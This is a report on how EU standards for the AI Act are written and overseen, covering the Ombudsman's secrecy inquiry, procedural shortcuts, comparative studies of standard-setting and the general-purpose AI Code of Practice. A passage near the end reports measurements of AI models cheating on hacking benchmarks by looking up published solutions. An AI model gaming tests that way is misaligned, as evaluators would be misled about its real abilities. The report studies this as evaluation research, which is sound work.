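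The deadline for the AI standards passed in August 2025, so the Commission could argue that lateness alone meets one of the listed conditions for most of the standards. Whether citation is still likely "within a reasonable period" is a matter of judgement, but several drafts have reached public enquiry, which makes it harder to argue that no standard is coming. Only the condition on fundamental rights directly concerns whether a standard protects people. The Commission can hardly use that condition once it has cited the standard, because it would first have to withdraw the citation and so admit that its own assessment had been wrong.

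The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman on 12 February 2026 that "at this stage" it was "not planning to develop common specifications" for AI, but that it would reconsider if it found a finished standard inadequate. It was considering guidance to fill gaps left by late standards, though guidance does not give providers a presumption of conformity. No change of plan is known since then. When it proposed a new regulation on standardisation in October 2026, the Commission still described common specifications as a fallback, according to EUbusiness.

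This matters for the theory that an industry is stricter with itself when threatened with intervention. The Commission's reply suggests that a committee will probably not lose control of the text for being late, but might if the text is deficient. The threat of losing control over a deficient text is more useful for safety. It would be more convincing if the Commission had draft specifications ready, because a committee may doubt that officials can write technical rules quickly after rejecting a standard.

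Writing common specifications would also raise legal problems. Sweden's National Board of Trade warns in *Common Specifications* that copyright is still unresolved, which affects whether such specifications can be freely accessible and compatible with international standards. If the Commission wanted to reuse most of a JTC 21 draft and tighten one clause, it might need permission from the bodies whose work it was replacing.

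The checks differ in whether they address what a standard requires or only how people produced it:

| Check | When it happens | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | Before drafting | Substance: topics, tests and any levels it asks for |
| Progress reports | During drafting | Procedure: timing and participation |
| Commission observers | During drafting | Mainly whether the text fits the law |
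| Commission's assessment | Before citation | Substance, compared with the law and the request |
| Formal objection | Before or after citation | Substance, if a government or the Parliament raises it |
| Court of Justice | Usually after citation | The meaning of a clause, or access to the text |
| European Ombudsman | At any stage | The Commission's conduct |

None of them includes a test of real AI systems, so a reviewer could follow every step and still not know whether a CV-ranking tool that complies with the standard treats women fairly.

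### The complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It had questioned the Commission in writing, met its officials and sent them a lawyer's paper on openness in standardisation. In May 2025 it had also asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

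The group argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation.

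Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She asked the Commission 13 questions and requested documents, including the results of any interim reviews of the drafts. She observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices", not only technical ones, about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had earlier denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce and how they produce it, a position she found hard to reconcile with the case law.

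In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it has to monitor the work closely and assess the final text, but it rejected most of the demands for openness. It had already told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not hold the documents, because they are on a platform owned by CEN and the International Organization for Standardization. Five officials in the AI Office unit can open JTC 21's folders there with a personal login. The Commission can therefore tell members of the public who request the same papers under EU access law that it does not hold them.

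The Commission also argued that *Public.Resource.Org* covers only standards that the Commission itself has cited. A draft has no legal effect, so in its view no overriding public interest can justify disclosing drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

That argument is stronger for withholding drafts than for withholding affiliations. A company with a free copy of a nearly final draft might not buy the standard, but publishing a list of the experts' employers would not reduce sales. Data protection is a better reason to withhold names, but it would not prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing how many experts each company had sent, at least for larger companies. Waiting until a standard is cited to release it also means that the public sees the text only after it has taken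 effect, although anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that applying this rule to JTC 21 would shut out AI providers. That is a sound objection to excluding people with an interest, but Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked for disclosure, which would let a Microsoft engineer keep working on a draft while the public knew who employed the engineer. On publishing the standards groups' composition, the Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

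In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, dated 30 April 2026, Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and participant lists. The Commission's narrow reading of the ruling is therefore possible, but no court has confirmed it. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss what legal means the Commission has to require more openness from the standards bodies.

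### The Ombudsman's decision

European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society participation. Anjinho also found that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them.

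She nevertheless stressed that procedures for designing such measures should be transparent, since harmonised standards play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so. The headline of her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), mentions this request but not the finding in the Commission's favour.

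The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission. But the Commission has some influence over CEN and CENELEC, because it writes the terms of each request and the EU helps to fund their work. It could, for instance, require their regular progress reports to include a public breakdown of participants by type of employer.

The finding on substantive review does more than repeat the Commission's assurances, because Anjinho's staff inspected internal documents that outsiders cannot see. But an Ombudsman examines whether an institution has behaved properly, and Anjinho did not rule on whether the AI standards are strict enough or whether companies had weakened them. By late October, the Commission had cited only one of those standards, which covered management procedures. The harder reviews, of standards on accuracy and bias, were still to come.

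### The shortcut of October 2025

Three weeks after the inquiry began, CEN and CENELEC loosened their own procedure. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted what CEN and CENELEC called an "exceptional package of measures" to have the AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was the small group of active experts that would finish six delayed drafts.

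The boards also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote. Normally the national bodies comment and vote on a draft in the public enquiry, the working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote again on the revised text. Under the shortcut, a draft that passes the enquiry vote can be published. The comments are held for the next version, which JTC 21 is to start immediately after publishing the current one.

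A good comment could therefore arrive in time and still not improve the text that companies use. For example, a national body might support a draft on accuracy but point out that vendors could choose test photographs in which hardly anyone has dark skin. The committee could publish the draft with this gap. The Commission would then have to cite a standard with a known fault, restrict the citation, or refuse it and wait longer. The shortcut moves part of the work of correcting the text from the committee's many experts to a much smaller number of officials.

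CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as a balance between timely delivery and inclusiveness. They said they had consulted "institutional partners" and the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that national bodies could still vote against a draft they thought inadequate. The boards had good reason to hurry, because the high-risk rules were then due to apply from August 2026 and even standards that met the new target would have arrived after the first obligations took effect.

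MLex reported that people who led the work on several of the standards still asked the boards to restore the consensus process. Their objection has some merit, because an expert who receives a nearly finished text has much less influence than one who helps write it.

Skipping the vote has not produced standards quickly. A year later, EN 18286 was the only finished harmonised standard for the Act, and its working group had agreed the draft in the same week as the boards' meeting. Its wording changed between the enquiry and the final version, so the drafters made some corrections without waiting for a later edition. Legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules, which removes much of the original reason for skipping a vote.

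### Paying for other voices

The EU tries to correct the imbalance in resources by funding four organisations. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these annual averages, which cover all their work on standards and not only AI:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
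| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The grants total about €4.2 million. The organisation representing small firms receives nearly two-fifths, and the other three organisations share about €2.6 million. If one specialist costs €90,000 a year (an invented figure), ETUC's grant would pay for four people to cover every standard that affects workers, from machinery to recruitment software.

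EU funding does help the four organisations take part in standardisation. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and SBS and ETUC hold leading roles. ECOS follows the work but rarely joins the technical discussions. Some organisations outside the funding scheme are also active, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. A Commission evaluation from June 2025 found that EU funding has grown since 2015 and covers most of the four organisations' costs for operations, coordinating members and reporting. It also found that they still struggle with slow procedures, the cost of taking part, the governance of the standards bodies, and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

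Grants help with attendance and expertise, but they do not come with a vote. A consumer expert can present evidence of harm in the working group, but the national bodies can still adopt the text without acting on it. The Commission has therefore also urged national authorities to join the work, partly through a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. An official who joins through a national committee can influence the country's vote directly.

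### The proposed new regulation

The Commission has been preparing broader changes. It finished assessing the options at the end of May 2026, according to *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. The Commission planned to revise the 2012 regulation together with the general EU rules on product safety and market surveillance. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, explained their support for this approach in *European Product Act*. The proposal followed on 6 October 2026.

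Parts of the proposal would increase public oversight. EUbusiness reports that it includes new transparency and accountability requirements, as well as dedicated repositories giving free access to standards developed under EU law. The repositories would implement the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling, so that people would no longer have to request each standard. Adach, who writes for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, also lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence on standardisation. If the centre employed engineers who could test products, the Commission would depend less on companies for evidence about what is achievable.

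Other changes the Commission wants might weaken oversight. It wants to use more technical specifications from outside the European system, let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work, and allow interim documents to support conformity while drafting continues. These changes could bring in useful expertise, and they come with conditions and safeguards. But some outside specifications come from industry consortia, and an interim document may have gone through fewer rounds of criticism than a finished standard. The effect on oversight depends largely on whether the Commission would examine such texts as closely as it now examines harmonised standards.

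In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, SBS and two other business associations welcome the proposal's aims but ask for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a text and are unlikely to do so before the Commission's request for AI standards expires in February 2027. The new rules would therefore affect AI standards mainly when JTC 21 revises its first ones, including any it has published with enquiry comments still unanswered.

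## Studies comparing procedures for setting standards

The regulation the Commission proposed in October 2026 would change who takes part in standard-setting and how long it takes. It might also change what the standards require, but few researchers have compared safety standards written by different people, or by the same people under different rules. One careful comparison from 1990 covers four hazards in the United States.

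### Private and government standards for the same hazards

Governments often regulate where industry has already failed, so public standards may address harder problems than private ones, which would bias a simple comparison. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, reduced this bias by choosing hazards for which a private body and a federal agency had each written a standard. The hazards were dust explosions in grain elevators, aircraft fires, woodstoves, and gas heaters without a flue.

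Cheit had few pairs of public and private standards to compare. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing organisation, had more than 500 safety standards in force, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, had adopted about a dozen since 1973. Cheit left out trade associations and picked private bodies with good reputations, to find out how well private standard-setting can work. The results therefore probably make private standards as a whole look better than they are.

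Nobody had reliable figures for costs and benefits, so Cheit applied a rough test. A standard was reasonable if credible evidence suggested that its benefits were more than trivial and its costs were not far out of proportion to them. A standard could fail by being too strict or too lax.

| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | Too lax | Reasonable |
| Aircraft fires | Too strict | Too strict |
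| Woodstoves | Reasonable | Too strict |
| Gas heaters | Reasonable | Reasonable |

The grain case comes closest to what critics of industry-written standards expect. Between 1976 and 1987, 273 explosions in American grain facilities killed 146 people. The initial blast is often small, but it shakes settled dust into the air, and that dust fuels bigger explosions. A facility can prevent sparks, remove the dust, or both. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), whose members include firefighters, insurers and manufacturers, concentrated on sparks and left cleaning largely to managers' discretion. Its standard also applied only to new elevators, at most a few per cent of the total. The federal workplace regulator required cleaning once dust reached a set level, and its rule covered existing elevators too.

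Several companies opposed including cleaning rules in a common standard even though they already had similar rules of their own. The committee's standard was therefore weaker than what its more careful firms were already doing. Cheit thinks the companies objected less to the cost than to outsiders interfering with management. But the NFPA had a standard more than fifty years before the regulator considered writing one, and the regulator then took almost ten years to finish.

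The dispute over gas heaters was about one part, the oxygen depletion sensor. A heater in a closed room uses up oxygen and can start to produce poisonous carbon monoxide, and the sensor switches it off in time. The private committee discussed the sensor in 1971 and considered it unproven, and it was still giving that reason for not requiring it in 1979. In interviews with Cheit, people in the industry also said they thought poisoning happened only when owners misused the heater, and that they feared lawsuits if a sensor failed. While the federal agency was preparing a rule, the committee improved much else in its standard, but it made the sensor compulsory only after the agency had done so. None of the technical problems that manufacturers had predicted appeared in the next four years. Government action is thus part of the reason the private standard was rated "reasonable".

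The NFPA's standard on aircraft fires was stricter than the federal aviation regulator's. The engineers on its committee followed professional norms in deciding how many extinguishers an airliner should carry, and they never discussed the cost. NFPA officials privately admitted that the standard made no economic sense. The strict standard may have been easy to agree on because the only apparent demand for it came from abroad, so American airlines had little reason to fight it.

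Consumers had almost no influence in these committees. An engineer at Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, told Cheit that the group had cast "the only negative vote" at many meetings, without effect. Other members sometimes argued for safety for their own reasons. Insurers wanted fewer claims, firefighters wanted fewer fires, and makers of dust-control equipment wanted customers. An airline's safety engineer took positions that some of the airline's managers opposed. UL did not need a consensus, because its staff wrote the standards and many manufacturers could not sell without its label.

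JTC 21's members include the testing company DEKRA. A count that puts DEKRA and Microsoft in the same "corporations" row may therefore overstate how united industry is. It would be more useful to know which members lose money when an AI system causes harm. For example, an insurer that covers employers against discrimination claims would have reason to want a strict test for CV-ranking tools.

Cheit also found that private bodies tend to act early and keep revising, while agencies often write one rule after a disaster and then leave it alone. The strength test in the American government's standard for car seats, for example, has not changed since 1967. A weak private standard may therefore have a better chance of improving than a weak government one, if someone on the committee wants to improve it.

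Cheit's four pairs of standards are enough to disprove the claim that private standards are always weaker, but too few to show how often they are. The verdicts also rest on one researcher's judgement. In the two cases involving household products, the agency knew the private standard and wrote its own rule to fill the gaps. Its woodstove rule, for instance, covered only labels. The comparison therefore can't show what the agency would have required if no private standard had existed.

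### Commercial interest and the time to agreement

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), an early version of an article published in 2012, the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules that let computers communicate over the internet. The sample contained 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. These were not safety standards. In those years the IETF changed from a largely academic community into one where companies had a lot of money at stake.

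Simcoe measured commercial interest in each working group with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of internet domains on the group's mailing list over the previous year that ended in .com or .net. The measure is crude because it reflects who was on the list, not who wrote the text.

Groups with more companies might also have been slower because they handled harder technical problems. To account for this, Simcoe used the fact that the IETF endorses some documents as standards and publishes others only as information or experiments, all through the same procedure. Companies have good reason to dispute what gets endorsed and much less reason to dispute the rest, so the time taken to publish unendorsed documents indicates how long the work would take without such disputes.

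In the main estimate, each extra percentage point of company domains went with 4.5 more days for standards and 3.3 fewer days for the other documents. The estimated effect of commercial conflict is the difference:

4.5 − (−3.3) = 7.8 days per percentage point

The companies' share rose by about 30 points over the decade, which implies a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months, when the average standard took 774 days. Other versions of the calculation gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point. Looking only at standards, without the informational papers, gives 4.2 days per point, or about four months over the decade. This is fairly strong evidence that commercial interest slowed agreement, but the size of the effect depends on how good a comparison the informational papers provide.

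In Simcoe's mathematical model, a committee that takes longer to agree can produce a better standard. Each member promotes a proposal, the proposals improve over time, and the committee adopts one as soon as everybody prefers it to waiting longer. Suppose members would accept a proposal of quality 60 if they did not care whose it was. If the winner stands to earn a lot, the others hold out in the hope that their own proposal will win, and the committee might not agree until somebody offers one of quality 75.

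A standard that takes longer to agree on may not be better if members win agreement through technical concessions, such as adding every company's favourite feature. In earlier drafts of Simcoe's paper, standards that took longer received more citations, but informational papers that took longer did not. This is consistent with longer negotiation producing better standards, but people may also argue longer over important standards and cite them more.

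*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models a committee in which the side that holds out longest wins. This can favour good proposals if their supporters are more determined, but immediately picking a proposal at random may be better when delay does a lot of harm. A neutral person who breaks deadlocks can help even without knowing which proposal is best. In real committees, the members who can hold out longest are often those whose employers pay them to attend, so delay can favour their proposals over better ones.

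Companies may also have less reason to agree on safety standards than on internet standards. A company loses customers if its software can't communicate with anyone else's, so it wants the committee to agree on something. But a company facing a costly safety requirement may prefer no agreement at all. Delay can still be worthwhile, as in the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which ended with a text closer to the AI Act.

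Other quantitative work has mostly examined patents, alliances between companies and whose proposals succeed. Aija Leiponen found in 2008 that a firm's position in a network of alliances was related to the success of its proposals for mobile phone standards. In 2018, Justus Baron and Daniel Spulber described a much larger database of standards documents and the membership and rules of standards bodies. These data can help researchers measure influence, but a company's proposal may also succeed because it was the best one. To study safety, researchers would also need to know what each standard required and what happened to the people it was supposed to protect.

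### The American one-third rule

Limiting industry's seats on standards committees is an obvious way to limit its influence. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies and approves their standards, is known for allowing no single interest more than a third of the seats on a safety committee, though its actual rule is less strict.

Under ANSI's (2025) procedures, a standards body sorts a committee's voting members into interest categories. It must consider at least three: producers, users and a general group for anyone outside the other categories. "Historically", according to the procedures, balance has meant that no category makes up more than a third of a safety committee or a majority of any other committee. If one does, and ANSI has not approved a different definition of balance, the body must seek members from other groups, but it does not have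 to remove anyone or stop work. ANSI requires no test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

Producers with a third of the seats can still be powerful. One of ANSI's example voting rules requires approval by two-thirds of those who vote. If all 12 members of a committee voted, four producers would need only one ally to block a text. That ally might also be a business, since "users" can include the companies that buy a product.

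The effect of a balance rule also depends on how a standards body defines its membership categories. In 2026, ANSI announced a proposed standard on repairing medical devices with four categories, which were industry, regulators, users and general interest. For a proposed standard on indoor air, temperature and related conditions, it listed ten, including producers, designers, owners, testing companies and trade associations. With ten categories, businesses could hold most of the seats while no category came near a third. Such fine divisions may be sensible, because a building's owner and the maker of its ventilation system want different things. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance rule, but enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation and complaining.

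The disclosure rules may be more useful than the fraction. Anyone with a direct interest can ask for each member's name, affiliation and category. The rules normally classify consultants by the business interests of their employers or sponsors, and require members who receive outside funding to disclose it. If JTC 21 had followed these rules, campaigners would not have had to search LinkedIn for its members. Even without consultants, slightly more than a third of the people they found were from corporations, though some of those companies might have counted as users of AI.

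No before-and-after study has measured whether the one-third rule makes standards safer. Cheit's cases provide a little indirect evidence. The NFPA also tries to balance its committees, and it produced both the weakest standard in the comparison and the one that went furthest beyond what the evidence supported. UL uses its standards long before ANSI reviews them, and its officials told Cheit that a refusal by ANSI would not stop UL from using them.

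Companies can also get around a balanced committee. In 1980 an NFPA committee supported changing the association's electrical code to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Members made the final decision at the annual meeting. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and members rejected the plastic conduit by 394 to 390. The association's board concluded that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that their conduct was not immune from competition law. Cheit reports that the NFPA has since given its Standards Council more authority and that members can no longer write new text on the convention floor.

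In that episode, established firms tried to keep out a rival, the danger Stigler had described, and presented their effort as a matter of fire safety. Limiting committee seats does little to prevent this. Balancing JTC 21's working groups would also do little if companies dominated the national committees that decide the votes.

### Japan's targets based on the best product

In 1998 Japan's legislators changed how the country sets energy standards for household appliances, cars and other equipment. Under the earlier system, officials set targets after asking manufacturers what improvements were possible. Under the new one, called Top Runner, they start from the most efficient product already on sale. By 2015 the scheme covered 31 types of product, according to the official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), which describes the procedure:

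1. Officials choose a type of product that sells in large numbers, uses a lot of energy and needs particular effort to improve.
2. A working group decides how to measure efficiency and divides the models into categories, for instance by size or function.
3. With industry's help, the efficiency of every model on sale is measured.
4. The group sets aside "specialty goods", finds the best remaining model and adds the improvement it expects from new technology.
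5. Manufacturers get between three and ten years to reach the target.
6. In the target year, officials compare it with the average efficiency of what each manufacturer sold in that category, weighted by sales.

The process generally takes a year and a half from proposal to law. The guide attributes this speed to the clear starting point, which leaves less to negotiate. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that a level of efficiency is impossible when a product already on sale reaches it. According to *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, if a manufacturer misses the target, the minister can publish its name, issue a recommendation or an order, and eventually impose a fine.

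Suppose five refrigerators of the same size sell equally well and use 300, 360, 400, 420 and 520 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A target based on the average would be 400, which the middle model already meets. Under Top Runner, the working group would start at 300, the figure for the most efficient model. If it expected technology to save another 5 per cent, the target would be 285, and even that model would have to improve.

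A manufacturer could still sell a less efficient model. If 60 per cent of its refrigerators used 260 kilowatt-hours and the rest used 320, its average would be 284, and it would pass. But if the working group had classed the 300-kilowatt-hour model as a specialty product, the starting point would have been 360 and the target 342. One decision about which product to count would have weakened the target by 57 kilowatt-hours. (All these figures are invented.)

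The real results mostly exceeded expectations. ECCJ (2006), Japan's Energy Conservation Center, published these figures:

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Freezers | 1998–2004 | 22.9% | 29.6% |
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
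| Petrol cars | 1995–2004 | 23.0% (by 2010) | 22.0% |

The percentages are not all comparable, because those for refrigerators measure the cut in electricity use, while those for air conditioners measure the increase in cooling or heating per unit of electricity. An air conditioner improvement of 67.8 per cent means about 40 per cent less electricity for the same result.

According to bigEE, a German information site on energy efficiency, officials expected an average improvement of 35 per cent across 13 product groups, and manufacturers achieved 48 per cent. For refrigerators, bigEE reports a 43 per cent cut in energy use between 2005 and 2010, against an expected 21 per cent. These underestimates suggest that the working groups were too cautious about what engineers could do, even though the groups had started from the best product.

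These figures do not show how much of the improvement Top Runner caused. Appliances might have become more efficient anyway, as electronics improved and buyers paid attention to their bills. Nobody can observe the Japanese market without the programme, and a comparison with expectations depends partly on how modest those expectations were.

Industry also has several ways to influence a target. The guide lets the working group exclude products that are made to order, sold below cost to improve a company's image, not yet proven safe, or dependent on an uncertain technology with a very small market share. These exclusions are sensible, but manufacturers know most about which products qualify. Stakeholders also help to judge how much products can improve. For small air conditioners, they thought an improvement of only 3 to 4 per cent over the best 2005 models was feasible by 2010, according to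 the International Energy Agency's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*.

Manufacturers can also benefit from gaps in the measurements. ECCJ's reasons for revising standards include changes to the test methods that bring them closer to actual use. According to the guide, a new kind of product can take over the market before any target covers it. A company that launches an unusually efficient refrigerator may have to match that efficiency across its whole range a few years later, which gives it a reason to hold the model back. The sales label and the chance to burden slower rivals give it reasons to launch the model.

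*Household Applicances in Japan and the Philippines*, from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, points out the critics' main objection, that the best product may be a poor guide to what is technically and economically feasible. If the 300-kilowatt-hour refrigerator costs €400 more than the average one and electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, a household saves €30 a year and needs more than 13 years to recover the difference. Mass production might lower the price, but a working group has to guess by how much.

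Averaging across a company's sales makes sense for energy, because electricity saved in one kitchen offsets electricity wasted in another. It would be a bad rule for safety. Good hip implants sold to other patients don't help the patient with a faulty one, nor does a fair hiring tool elsewhere help an applicant whom a biased tool rejects. A safety version of Top Runner would need a minimum standard for every product, and probably for every group of people the product affects.

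### Limits based on the best available techniques

The EU uses a related method for pollution from large industrial plants, such as power stations, refineries and steelworks. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, each plant needs a permit, and the authorities must base the permit's conditions on the "best available techniques". A technique counts as available only if it is economically and technically viable for companies to use on an industrial scale.

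A Commission office in Seville first sets up a technical working group for each industry. Member states, companies, environmental organisations and the Commission send experts, who agree on the scope and collect data from operating plants, including each plant's emissions and equipment. Commission staff then draft a reference document and revise it after comments. The group tries to reach consensus at a final meeting, but a member who disagrees and supplies technical reasons can have a "split view" recorded in the published document.

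Companies take part throughout, but the Commission adopts the main conclusions as binding law after a committee of member states votes on them. The conclusions usually contain a range of emission levels that plants achieve with the best available techniques. Within four years, national authorities must update existing permits so that emissions stay within the range. They can allow a plant to exceed the range if its location or technical features would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

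The conclusions for large power stations, adopted in 2017, show what this can achieve. Existing large plants burning hard coal had to keep nitrogen oxides between 65 and 150 milligrams per cubic metre, as a yearly average. The directive had allowed 200, though it averaged emissions over shorter periods. The upper limit of 150 was therefore a moderate tightening, and the cleanest plants were emitting less than half that amount. The review began in 2011 and operators had until 2021 to comply, so the whole cycle took about ten years.

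Sulphur dioxide emissions from large combustion plants in the EU fell by roughly three-quarters between 2004 and 2015. The fall shows that regulation and cleaner fuel can produce large cuts, but it came before the 2017 conclusions, so it provides little evidence about their effect. Earlier directives had already set limits, and some countries were burning less coal.

Greenpeace reported in 2015 that more than half of the roughly 350 members of the working group for the power station review worked for the companies concerned or for their lobby groups. Some of them sat in national delegations, so counting only the industry's own seats would have missed them. Greenpeace was campaigning for stricter limits, and its count does not show what the range would have been with different members. Companies also supply much of the data, and a range based on poorly chosen plants could make ordinary performance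 look like the best.

Even a demanding range can lose much of its effect when authorities write the permits. The law let them set a coal plant's limit anywhere from 65 to 150 milligrams, and they mostly chose the lenient end. A 2024 revision of the directive therefore requires them to set the strictest limit that the plant can achieve within the range. Member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law, so it is too early to measure the effect.

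JTC 21 could borrow parts of this procedure without excluding company engineers. The experts would supply measurements and arguments, public officials would write the text, and a dissenting consumer expert could point to a published record of the objection. The Commission would need more technical staff for this. The power station review also shows that government seats do not guarantee independence if governments fill them with people from the industry.

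### Which results apply to AI?

Evidence on these procedures comes mostly from fields where people had already agreed what to measure. According to Top Runner's guide, many kinds of commercial equipment remain outside the programme because nobody has an objective way to measure their efficiency. The good results for refrigerators therefore don't show how the method would work for a product whose quality is hard to define.

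A similar method looks feasible for some AI systems. A public laboratory could run every vendor's stadium camera system on the same recordings, which the vendors had not seen, and count the false alarms. It would have to compare the systems at the same rate of detecting banned fans, because otherwise a system that never raised an alarm would score best. It would also have to report results for different groups of visitors and repeat the test in poor light. A working group could then start from the best system that performed well under all these conditions and decide how long the others needed to catch up.

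Recruitment software would be harder to rank, because nobody observes how well the rejected applicants would have done. If a committee measured agreement with past hiring decisions instead, the top-ranked product might be the one that most accurately copied an employer's old prejudices. Basing the standard on that product would then push every vendor to copy them too.

Differences between the sectors also limit any comparison of the procedures. Japan's working groups dealt with products that companies redesign every few years, while a power station may run for forty years. American safety committees worked under the threat of liability suits, which made manufacturers cautious about the heater sensor and may have made them more careful elsewhere. If Top Runner raised efficiency faster than an NFPA committee improved grain safety, the reason might be the procedure, but it might also be the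 product, the law or the cost of the remedy.

A better test would change only the procedure and keep the product and the measurement the same. When JTC 21 revises its first standards, for example, the Commission could ask two groups to propose limits for the same stadium systems, using the same test results. One group would have the committee's usual membership. The other would have no members with a financial interest in the outcome, but could question the vendors' engineers. If the groups proposed different limits, their written reasons would show whether the vendors had contributed knowledge that the others lacked or had simply argued for looser limits. A single trial would not be conclusive, but it would test the effect of who writes a standard more directly than any of these studies.

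## Standards for the most advanced AI models

The Commission could probably find engineers who understand stadium cameras and don't work for a vendor. Finding such engineers is harder for the most advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Act regulates these models separately from high-risk systems, under rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many different tasks. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes such risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

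### Few firms, immature tests and fast change

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the EU's main guidance on these extra duties, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. Much of the evidence about a model's safety comes from its developer's own experiments. Outsiders can question the released product, but they usually can't use the version without safety training, which shows what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. They may also be unable to read the model's full chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

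The tests are immature too. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, describe AI risk assessment as relatively immature and want the Act to serve at first as a framework for learning what works. Measurements of cheating, for example, can differ widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its records from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, then tested 22 models on 23 tasks. They passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, such as by searching the internet for published solutions. Cheated passes therefore made up about 15 per cent of all attempts, about fifty times NIST's figure.

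The two figures need not contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed. But a committee that relied on NIST's figure would have thought the problem negligible. NIST warns that its method may miss cases, and UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds.

Even the four-year average the Commission hopes to reach for new standards would be slow for this technology. In July 2025 the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Sixteen months later, the security company Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and its latest reports covered five models from OpenAI and Google dated within nine days of each other.

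### A code in place of a standard

Until a harmonised standard exists, providers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission published one on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the providers' duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its safety chapter is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

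Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all of it by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. This is a milder benefit than the presumption of conformity, which signatories don't get and which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. Companies that haven't signed have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

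The Commission is not known to have requested standards for these models. Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act allows such a request, but the current request covers ten areas that all concern high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for MLex, wrote that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. By then, the largest developers will have built their procedures around the Code. A standards committee would probably start from the Code, much as American regulators started from the carmakers' recommended practice for seats.

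### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission appointed them chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups and published their names. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. In this respect the Code's procedure was more open and independent than JTC 21's.

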